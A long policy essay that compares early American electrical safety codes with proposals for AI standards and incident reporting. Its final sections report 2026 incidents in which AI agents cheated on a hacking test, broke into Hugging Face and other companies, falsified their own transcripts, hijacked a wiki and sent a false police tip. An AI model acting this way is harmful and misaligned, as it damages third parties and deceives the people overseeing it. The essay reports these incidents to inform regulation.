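The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it sounds. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but they planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a result could leave, and the only deterrent would be the embarrassment this might cause.

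It is also unclear which companies the authority would cover. Hassabis had the most powerful systems in mind, but without a law the authority could bind only companies that agreed to join. Some of the most likely candidates have reservations. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and unscientific. He was attacking the warnings behind the plan, which is only indirect evidence of his view of the authority itself. Both companies signed the White House accord two weeks later, so they do not object to every form of outside checking.

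Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect.

His worry is most serious for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. These developers can test a model before release, but afterwards they cannot monitor every user, add a filter to every copy or withdraw the model. A standard that required those controls would in effect ban open weights, and the three organisers would lose little because their best models are closed. The rule could still be right, since a model that nobody can recall may be more dangerous, but competitors with closed models are poorly placed to decide that alone. Cost could also exclude smaller companies. Even the most basic audit that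 Brundage and colleagues describe would be a serious expense for a start-up, though trivial for Google.

The companies that recommended the 1897 Code had worked with architects, engineers and insurers. A standards authority that only AI developers control would have no powerful member that, like the insurers, loses money when a weak standard lets an accident happen. Under the Allied Tube ruling, it would also face legal risk if its rules shut out rivals and it had no safeguards against its members' bias. Seats for insurers, large customers, independent researchers and open-weight developers would reduce both problems but slow agreement.

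### What Congress could decide

Congress could decide by law who writes the standards, as a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would do. Other proposals also need someone to write standards. For example, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed twice-yearly audits, which require criteria that auditors can apply. The FRONTIER Act starts from each developer's own safety framework, which avoids waiting for a committee but lets companies make different promises.

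A statute could give the job of writing standards to a federal agency or to a private body supervised by one, as with FINRA. A supervised private body would address the main weakness of the developers' plan, since companies could no longer avoid a rule by leaving. It would also draw on engineers whom the government may struggle to hire. But the supervising agency would need enough expertise to recognise a weak standard. Europe's experience suggests that any such statute should also say what developers have to do if the standards are late. Otherwise a slow committee, or a company that benefits from delay, can postpone the law.

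### How far AI could move in one code cycle

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and counts the length at which a system succeeds half the time. If the trend continued for *t* months, this length would grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

One three-year cycle of the National Electrical Code is long enough for task length to double ten times, a factor of 1,024. METR found that public models could already complete some tasks of up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would extend that to tasks that need almost 14 years of full-time work. The table applies the same formula to other intervals.

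| Interval | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between AIUC-1's quarterly tests | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Average wait for the next Code edition | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| Full Code cycle | 3 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| European Commission's target for writing a standard | 4 years | 13 | about 10,000 times |
| Current European average | 6 years | 20 | about 1 million times |

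The 18-month figure holds if a hazard is discovered at a random point in the cycle and the next edition addresses it. The European averages come from The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) and cover all kinds of standards.

A trend measured over a few years cannot support the last rows as a forecast. A factor of a million would mean tasks that take a person more than 13,000 years. Growth may slow, or it may speed up if AI systems do more of the research. METR also works largely with software tasks, and a system that completes a long task half the time may be too unreliable to use without supervision.

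A thousandfold increase in task length does not mean a thousandfold increase in danger. A model that can work on its own for a month could do harm that a model limited to an hour could not, but it might also have better safeguards. Electrical wiring rules did not become obsolete each time Americans used more electricity. A rule about insulation, for example, stayed useful because the physics of leaking current did not change.

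The calculation does show that the capability tests in an AI standard will age badly. Suppose a standard treats a model as safe to release if it cannot complete a set of hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. Within months, every new model could complete them, and the standard would no longer distinguish a moderately dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. Better defences could also make an old threshold needlessly strict. A duty to keep logs, report incidents or name the person who can stop a release would last much longer. A committee on a three-year cycle could write those duties but would be too slow to maintain the tests.

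### Faster instruments

A standards body can publish a provisional text and improve it later. For example, UL issued UL 3115, its requirements for products that contain AI, without waiting for full consensus. ISO issues "publicly available specifications", which need less agreement than a full standard and expire unless a committee renews or converts them. It published one on the safety of AI in road vehicles in December 2024. The National Fire Protection Association can similarly issue a tentative interim amendment to correct an urgent problem in the National Electrical Code between editions.

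In October 2026 the European Commission proposed to use more of these shortcuts. It wants to let companies rely on a committee's interim work to show compliance, to accept suitable specifications from outside the official bodies, and to clarify when it may use "common specifications" if standards are missing. It expects the changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, so it may come too late for the first AI standards. It would help later ones, although even four years is longer than a Code cycle.

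Companies that follow a provisional standard may have to redo work when it changes. In 1896, changing rules left electric light companies with material they could not use. An AI developer might likewise build a testing programme around an interim standard and then have to rebuild it. That risk is reasonable where the alternative is no standard at all, particularly if the interim standard has an expiry date and the committee explains which parts it expects to change.

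A code of practice can be written faster still. In the EU, independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose AI models between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. This took ten months, less than a quarter of the time EN 18286 took from request to legal effect. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about sevenfold in ten months, which is a large change for a code to cover but much less than a thousandfold.

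The code was quick partly because it has less legal force. Developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. They can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show compliance another way. For a new risk, a quick code may still be the better choice, because a code that most leading developers follow this year can do more good than a stronger standard that arrives several generations of models later.

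Rule-writers can also regulate how a company works instead of how it designs its models. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. Such requirements apply equally to this year's models and next year's. The code of practice also contains some, including a measure that requires a developer to divide responsibility for its most serious risks into four roles: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is effective. Another measure requires that the people in those roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

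Process rules, like management-system certificates, do not guarantee a safe product, and they can be vague. Explaining what the measure on the four roles requires took a legal analysis and a detailed checklist in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code appeared.

The two kinds of rule work better together. A slow committee could write the lasting duties, including a duty to pass current tests, and put the tests and thresholds in a separate list that a smaller group revises every few months. The factory mutuals did this with the Code and their quarterly list of approved fittings. Their list could change quickly without a vote because the mill owners trusted the people who kept it, whose companies would pay if a fitting caused a fire. The people who keep an AI list would need a comparable reason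 to get it right.

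## How accidents and injury data changed electrical rules after 1900

Fire insurers heard about every fire they had to pay for. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the committee behind the National Electrical Code paid no claims, so they had to learn of problems from other people, through a UL newsletter, insurers' files, surveys of inspectors and, from the 1970s, federal injury statistics. These sources were much better at showing that a danger existed than how common it was.

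### How news of accidents travelled

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started its newsletter, *Electrical Data*, in 1915. It had a section called "Fires and Accidents Reported due to Electrical Causes", which was meant to show UL's engineers conditions of special interest. UL says the section contained hundreds of reports. They described, for example, a labourer killed when he hit 5,000-volt wires with an iron bar and a fisherman killed when his steel rod touched a power line. Neither death involved a faulty appliance, so a stricter appliance test would not have prevented either.

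Insurers had more records, but these often lacked the right details. Bunten, Donaldson and McDowell (1974), in *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use*, searched for evidence on aluminum house wiring for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a new federal agency. They found that some insurance records gave a building's type and general location but not the fire's cause. Investigators mostly studied fires that involved a death, a heavy loss, suspected arson or a lawsuit. Fire departments sometimes called a fire electrical because they did not know its cause, and reportedly only two in the country had an investigator who was also a master electrician. The electrical inspectors' association surveyed about 1,100 chief inspectors on accidents in 1973, and 227 replied.

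The CPSC's own injury database also provided little evidence on whether the metal in house wiring contributed to accidents. It held 65 detailed investigations of accidents with house wiring and outlets. In 44 of them, the metal was clearly irrelevant, as when someone had pushed a bobby pin into a socket. In the other 21, investigators did not record the metal.

Reports from the public came in faster. After a 1974 newspaper article on aluminium wiring, CPSC received 404 calls from the New York area in under three weeks, and 179 of the callers described hazards such as scorched walls and burned sockets. The calls were useful as a warning, but their number depended on how many people had read the article.

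### Five hazards and their remedies

The table shows when each of five hazards was discovered and when safety requirements for it became mandatory. The dates for hoverboards and e-bikes come from announcements by the CPSC, UL and New York City.

| Case | Hazard known | Remedy existed | Standard published | Use compulsory | Deaths or fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-fault interrupters | Shock deaths by the 1880s; pool deaths studied by 1966 | 1962 | UL 943, by 1976 | Sockets near pools 1971; outdoors 1973; bathrooms 1975; kitchens 1987 | About 490 deaths a year involving consumer products, 1971–1980 |
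| Aluminium house wiring | By 1968 | Copper wire, throughout; improved switches and sockets, June 1972 | New UL tests, 1971–1972 | From September 1971 where local law required UL approval; no general duty to repair old homes | Two deaths in one 1974 fire; total unknown |
| Arc-fault interrupters | Arcing long known; CPSC request 1992 | Late 1990s | UL 1699, February 1999 | New bedrooms, January 2002 | Over 40,000 fires and 350 deaths a year from arc faults and similar problems |
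| Hoverboards | Late 2015 | Safer batteries and chargers, already in other products | UL 2272, outline February 2016, full standard November 2016 | No national law; CPSC threatened enforcement from February 2016 | 52 fires reported in under three months |
| E-bikes in New York | By 2019 | By 2020 | UL 2849, January 2020 | September 2023 | 18 deaths in 2023 from batteries in e-bikes and similar vehicles |

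The "Hazard known" column is the least certain. Merrill's records already showed in 1896 that current escaping into metalwork caused many burn-outs. If arc faults count as a known hazard from that date, the remedy took a century rather than seven years.

### Ground-fault interrupters

A fuse protects wires from overheating but does little to protect a person from shock. The human body has a resistance of at least about 500 ohms, so a person who touches a 120-volt wire while in contact with the ground may carry up to

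120 volts ÷ 500 ohms = 0.24 amperes, or 240 milliamperes

Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how much current people could survive. An electricians' forum post, *history of the gfci*, dates his first experiments to 1941, when healthy volunteers held a copper wire in one hand and rested the other on a brass plate. Above a certain current, a person's muscles seize and the hand cannot let go. The National Bureau of Standards' 1976 *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* gives his safe limits as 9 milliamperes for men and 6 for women. He had no reliable figure for children. A household fuse allows 15 amperes, more than 1,600 times the limit for men.

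A ground-fault interrupter compares the current flowing out on one wire with the current returning on the other. If less returns, some is leaking to the ground, perhaps through a person. The usual American device cuts the power when the difference exceeds 5 milliamperes. At a difference of 240 milliamperes, it does so in about a fortieth of a second, so the victim would probably feel a shock but survive.

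Engineers had used the idea to protect high-voltage lines since the 1920s, decades before the household device. The typical setting was 20 to 40 amperes, which German engineers later lowered to half an ampere for industrial equipment. The household remedy was missing until the American version of 1962, which was 4,000 times more sensitive than a 20-ampere setting.

After the ground-fault circuit interrupter appeared in 1962, the delay was mostly in the rules. Dalziel (1966), in *Electric Shock Hazards of Fresh Water Swimming Pools*, examined six serious accidents, five of them fatal. The National Electrical Code first mentioned the interrupter in 1968. CPSC says that edition required it for underwater pool lights, but the National Bureau of Standards, which compared successive editions, reports only a recommendation for sockets near pools. It dates the first requirement for those sockets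 to 1971, nine years after the device appeared. Requirements for bathrooms came 13 years after the device and those for kitchens 25 years after, although the hazard of water in kitchens was already known.

Some of the caution was reasonable. An interrupter could cost $50, and some older appliances in normal operation leaked nearly enough current to trip one. The 1971 Code suggested interrupters for boatyards, but the 1975 edition dropped the suggestion, apparently because boats leaked too much current. The Code also required them on construction sites from January 1974, but in July the federal workplace safety agency postponed enforcement while it reconsidered.

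A national survey by the electrical manufacturers, reported in January 2001, found that a significant share of installed ground-fault circuit interrupters did not work, according to CPSC. Power surges and damp had damaged some, and electricians had connected others backwards, which left the socket live but unprotected. New requirements in UL 943 took effect in 2003 and 2006, according to CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008). Without the survey, the rule-writers could have kept counting these homes as protected.

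### Aluminium house wiring

UL approved aluminium wiring before it became a problem. It recognised aluminium cable for houses in 1957, and until 1966 it considered most ordinary switches and sockets suitable for either metal. Builders used little aluminium until copper became expensive in the mid-1960s. The high price also led manufacturers to replace the brass screws in switches and sockets with plated steel. Each change might have seemed minor, but later laboratory tests found that zinc-plated steel and aluminium wire worked poorly together.

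Joints in aluminium wiring failed slowly as the metal expanded, contracted and formed an oxide that resisted current. By 1968 UL was hearing of trouble. It surveyed the industry in 1969 and tightened its tests for wire in 1970. From September 1971 it withdrew approval of every existing switch and socket for use with aluminium. Until the first replacement passed the new tests in June 1972, any city that required UL-approved parts had in effect banned aluminium wiring. A few places had acted earlier, including Huntington Beach, California, which banned it in September 1970.

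Three years is quick for the Code, but builders kept installing aluminium cable in the meantime. Aluminium industry figures reproduced by Bunten and colleagues show that manufacturers produced 2.5 billion feet of aluminium house cable from 1960 to 1971. About 70 per cent of it was made in 1969 or later, after the first reports had reached UL.

UL acted without reliable figures, and the figures people cited were often wrong. Its 1969 survey, run jointly with the manufacturers' association, reported that aluminium failed seven times as often as copper. Only 13.5 per cent of the inspectors and contractors replied, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to answer. The ratio apparently later became a public claim that aluminium-wired homes were seven times as likely to have a fire.

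Prince George's County in Maryland reported 100 fires in aluminium-wired houses in ten years. Bunten and colleagues found 11 incidents over 18 months in the county's file, of which seven were fires and four had damaged a building. The chief inspector had reached 100 by counting potential fires, allowing for complaints he had not filed, and multiplying the resulting ten a year by ten. Adjusted for the smaller number of such houses in earlier years, the same records implied about 25 fires in the decade. Another 14 months of records showed no new fires, which lowered the estimate to 14.

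Bunten and colleagues concluded that the evidence could neither establish a significant hazard statistically nor rule one out. They did not blame the inspectors, who needed only a reasonable suspicion to act. That seems right, because if UL had waited for a sound estimate, builders would have wired many more homes in the meantime.

Better evidence came later from a national survey, described in CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011). Aluminium-wired homes built before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired ones to have at least one outlet connection in a "fire hazard condition", meaning sparks, charring or a cover screw at 149°C. This is strong evidence that the joints were dangerous, but it does not show that these homes had 55 times as many fires.

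Repairing existing homes proved harder than changing new ones. In 1977 the CPSC sued 26 manufacturers to make them warn the public and repair the wiring in, by its estimate, up to two million homes. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979), the D.C. Circuit judges doubted that the agency had this power and sent the case back to the lower court. Congress had given the agency authority over consumer products but not over housing, and people usually buy wiring as part of a house. In 2011 the agency was still recommending repairs to homeowners. It considered even the improved switches and sockets of 1972 "at best, an incomplete repair" because some had failed in tests with older wire.

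### Arc-fault interrupters

An arc fault is a spark across a break in a wire or a loose connection. It can exceed 10,000°F and set fire to wood inside a wall while drawing too little current to trip a breaker. In 1992, the CPSC asked the industry to make a protective device a priority. ANSI's *Stopping Fires before They Start* describes how a group of circuit-breaker manufacturers spent two years working on a rough draft based on the rules for ground-fault interrupters, then sent a proposal to UL in October 1997. UL had to devise new tests because the device must distinguish dangerous arcs from harmless ones, such as the spark inside a light switch.

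UL published the standard in February 1999, after seven years of work. The Code committee had received proposals to make the device compulsory during development, and the 1999 Code required it in new bedrooms from January 2002, only three years after the standard was published. It probably helped that the companies drafting the standard would sell the device. Their interest is a reason to want independent evidence of how many fires the device prevents, though it does not make the rule a bad one.

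### Hoverboards and e-bikes

Hoverboards, two-wheeled electric boards, became a popular gift in late 2015, and some caught fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 fires in 24 states between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. UL had test requirements for the boards, UL 2272, ready that February. On 18 February the commission told manufacturers and sellers that it would consider boards defective if they did not meet these requirements, and that it could seek recalls or stop imports. In July companies recalled about half a million boards. UL published the full consensus standard in November, nine months after the commission began relying on the requirements.

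E-bikes, by contrast, had a safety standard years before New York City required sellers to meet it. In January 2020, UL published UL 2849, which covers an e-bike's battery, motor and charger as one system. The city had already seen battery fires, but sellers could ignore the standard, and many riders, including delivery workers, had reason to buy a cheaper bike. In 2022, the city's fire department counted about 220 fires and six deaths from batteries in e-bikes and similar vehicles. The council then required certification for bikes on sale from September 2023, 44 months after the standard appeared. Battery fires killed eighteen people in 2023. The law applied only to sales, so it did not affect uncertified bikes already in people's homes.

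### What arrived late

The obligation to adopt a remedy came late for e-bikes and, after 1962, for ground-fault interrupters, whereas for arc faults the remedy itself came late. Aluminium wiring is a mixed case, because copper had been available throughout but nobody had a good way to fix the homes that already had aluminium. For hoverboards, both the standard and the pressure to follow it arrived within a few months.

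The technical difficulty of the problem therefore explains only some of the delay. Hoverboards and e-bikes had the same type of battery and depended on the same laboratory. The main difference was that a national regulator used its existing powers against hoverboards, while New York had to pass a law to deal with e-bikes. Hoverboards were also easier to take off the market because they were mostly toys, while people used e-bikes to earn a living.

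Old equipment added to the delay in every case. The Code seldom applies to existing wiring, so a requirement for new homes can take generations to reach most people. *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, from the electrical safety charity ESFI, cites a CPSC estimate that 43 million American homes may still have no ground-fault protection.

These five cases are well known because people were hurt, so they make late rules seem more common than they are. When UL's engineers found a fault in testing and the manufacturer corrected it, the correction did not appear in any accident report.

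### The Iroquois Theatre

The Iroquois Theatre fire killed 602 people in 1903, when the Code was already in print and UL had a laboratory in the same city. The theatre was about five weeks old, and its owners had advertised it as "absolutely fireproof". City officials had let it open before its fire precautions were finished. People trying to escape found some exits locked and others fastened with latches they did not know how to open.

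The disaster was mostly a failure to enforce fire precautions that people already understood, rather than simply a failure of electrical standards. A better wiring rule might have prevented the spark, but any theatre with painted scenery and hot lamps would have a fire eventually. Electrical codes did not cover exits, and inspectors were responsible for keeping an unfinished building closed.

### Whether deaths and fires fell

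Electrocutions in the United States fell from an average of 1,101 a year between 1971 and 1980 (Deerwester, 2022) to 300 a year between 2018 and 2020 (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023, *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products*). Those involving consumer products fell from 491 to about 100 a year. In the years between, the total was 810 in 1985 and 560 in 1995 (Ault, *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*), and 411 in 2001 (Chowdhury, 2004, *2001 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*). The population grew by about half over the whole period, so the risk to each person fell even further.

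The ground-fault interrupter surely saved many lives. An earlier UL study estimated that it was 81 to 95 per cent effective in preventing electrocution. CPSC used that range to estimate that protecting the remaining circuits in homes would prevent another 75 to 88 deaths a year.

But deaths that did not involve consumer products fell too, by 67 per cent, from about 610 a year to 200. Many of these deaths happened at work or involved power lines, where a household interrupter would have made little difference. Product-related deaths fell by 80 per cent, to about 100 a year by 2018 to 2020. If they had fallen by only 67 per cent, there would have been about 160 a year. The difference of about 60 deaths a year is a crude measure of what household devices and product standards added to the general trend. It may be too low, since rules also made workplaces safer and so contributed to that trend.

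Over the same period, manufacturers also reduced the current that leaked from appliances, added double insulation to tools and fitted more plugs with a grounding pin. *Leaving a Mark*, an article in the trade magazine EC&M that celebrates the ground-fault interrupter, acknowledges that the device was not solely responsible. Separating one rule's effect from the rest takes unusually good data. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* examined rules from 1987 and 1991 meant to protect people who dropped a dryer in the bath. It had to account for the number of dryers in use and the number of homes with interrupters, which would have saved some of the same people.

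The estimated fall in electrocutions also depends on how deaths are counted. ESFI advertises a 95 per cent drop in electrocutions from consumer products. A drop of that size from the 1970s average would leave about 25 deaths a year, but the lowest annual figure Hanway and colleagues give for 2011 to 2020 is 50. They had also raised the estimate for the early part of that decade from about 40 a year to between 50 and 70, simply by treating death certificates that mentioned no product as uncertain rather than irrelevant.

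Product-related deaths then rose from about 60 a year to 100, largely because of a new hobby, burning branching patterns into wood with high-voltage parts taken from microwave ovens. Even an oven that passed every safety test could supply these parts. About a third of the deaths reported to the CPSC from 2018 to 2020 explicitly involved this hobby.

The record on fires is less clear. In 1984 the CPSC attributed 205,000 home fires and 1,100 deaths a year to electricity, according to its *Electrical Safety Awareness Month*. ANSI's later figures of 40,000 fires and 350 deaths aren't directly comparable, because they cover arc faults and similar problems rather than all home fires of electrical origin. Electrical fires probably became less common as wiring improved, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure the decline.

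## How AI incidents reach the people who write rules

A mill owner whose building burned had good reason to tell his insurer, because he wanted to claim payment. But an AI developer whose model misbehaves gains little by telling anyone, and may lose customers or face a lawsuit. California and the European Union therefore require some incident reports. In 2026, models from at least four companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and California officials said the state's law did not cover the best known of these incidents.

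### What companies must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count as incidents. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside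 a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets specific deadlines for the companies that have signed it. The table compares both schemes with the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents.

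| Scheme | What it covers | Who receives reports | Deadline | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents that a model led to, directly or indirectly | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The code does not require publication |
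| OECD monitor | Harms and hazards described in the press | No one has to report | None | Public entries |

California requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. But it does not require a company to report a near miss by itself, and data on near misses appears only as background to a serious incident.

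The penalties differ too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so each fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a developer's yearly revenue. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

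A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the main rules for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system for the authorities that supervise these products.

Standards committees have no guaranteed access to the compulsory reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, though officials may pass them to the federal government, possibly including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Europe, the reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Commission officials observe the AI standards committee and could pass on lessons from the reports, but the code does not require them to.

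Committees can read the OECD's incident monitor, but the monitor depends on the press. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-generated explanation of why a news article describes an incident. This shows that a danger exists, but an engineer would need to know which safeguard failed.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and that it was unclear whether the attacker had taken customer data. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. They had been looking for ways to cheat on a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated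 with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

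METR reported on 26 August that agents had researched ways to alter their own records and had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This makes deception easier to establish, but the law would still require evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it must be reported, when the report is supposed to help the government decide whether to investigate.

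The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review the law requires covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Nobody has a duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

The EU code seems a better fit because it has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Whether the EU duty applied may therefore depend on the rest, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could use.

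### What turned up when people looked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's announcement and urged other developers to review their tests. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed a harmful software package from Claude Mythos 5, which then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

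The fourth incident happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing for an outside inquiry by METR. As it collected transcripts for METR to examine, it realised that its first search had missed some of them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. A committee working from the July account might have written rules about isolating test systems from the internet. Based on the September account, the rules would also need to include tests of how a model behaves when that isolation fails.

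Meta disclosed a similar break-in, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report.

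Outsiders discovered another case, in which OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and left about 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. It is also unclear which deadline applied, since there was no theft or measurable harm.

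These disclosures came close together partly because companies had started looking for incidents. Anthropic's January case had been in its logs for about seven months, so the cluster of reports between July and October does not mean models became more dangerous in July.

### What the incidents changed

Most of the direct consequences were changes in how companies work:

| Incident | How it became public | What followed |
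|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI | OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning and actions more closely; California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| Anthropic's four cases | Anthropic disclosed them | New tests before release, stricter terms for testing partners, and an agreement for METR to investigate |
| Meta and Google break-ins | The companies confirmed them | Both companies later signed the White House accord |
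| German wiki | Outside researchers found it | A report to the Commission; OpenAI promised a framework for disclosure |
| False police tip | Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

The closest link between the incidents and a written rule is the White House accord's call for controls against hacking. No published technical standard appears to have changed in response. On 4 September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called the breach a "warning shot" and asked companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

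After the breach, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI law, SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

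Other developments that followed the breach had separate causes. The Commission's enforcement powers began on a date fixed in the AI Act. California's SB 813, on certifying outside verifiers, was already before the legislature. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the developers' talks about a standards body to Demis Hassabis's July proposal rather than to September's alarm. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, according to Fortune (2026).

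OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on reporting incidents to outsiders. Yet in September the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The framework had evidently not settled when OpenAI should tell people about something like the wiki.

### Who investigates and who pays

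Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, and the inquiry did not cover its own investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marked. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back to fill gaps the team had pointed out.

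METR used free credits worth about $400,000 to run OpenAI's models, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. It did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

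The credits were not income for METR, so they gave it less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would have. But they also gave OpenAI some control over whether a thorough inquiry was possible. With its own budget, METR could have chosen another model, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

METR's need for good relations with developers is probably a bigger constraint. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the inquiry could not address what OpenAI's managers had known before the attack or whether they had responded properly.

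Anthropic offered METR broader terms. The agreement allows eight weeks, with possible extensions, and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees about confidential matters. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to invite anyone.

Public authorities can insist on answers. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, and the European Commission can demand documents and access to models. But these authorities are short of experts and staff. The European unit responsible had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Fire insurers had both the experts and a financial reason to use them. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for AI investigations without letting the company under investigation set the terms.

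### Whether near misses can do the work of small fires

AI incidents are better evidence than fires in one respect: an AI agent usually leaves a record that investigators can replay with one detail changed, which insurers could not do with a mill fire. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the target was real had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

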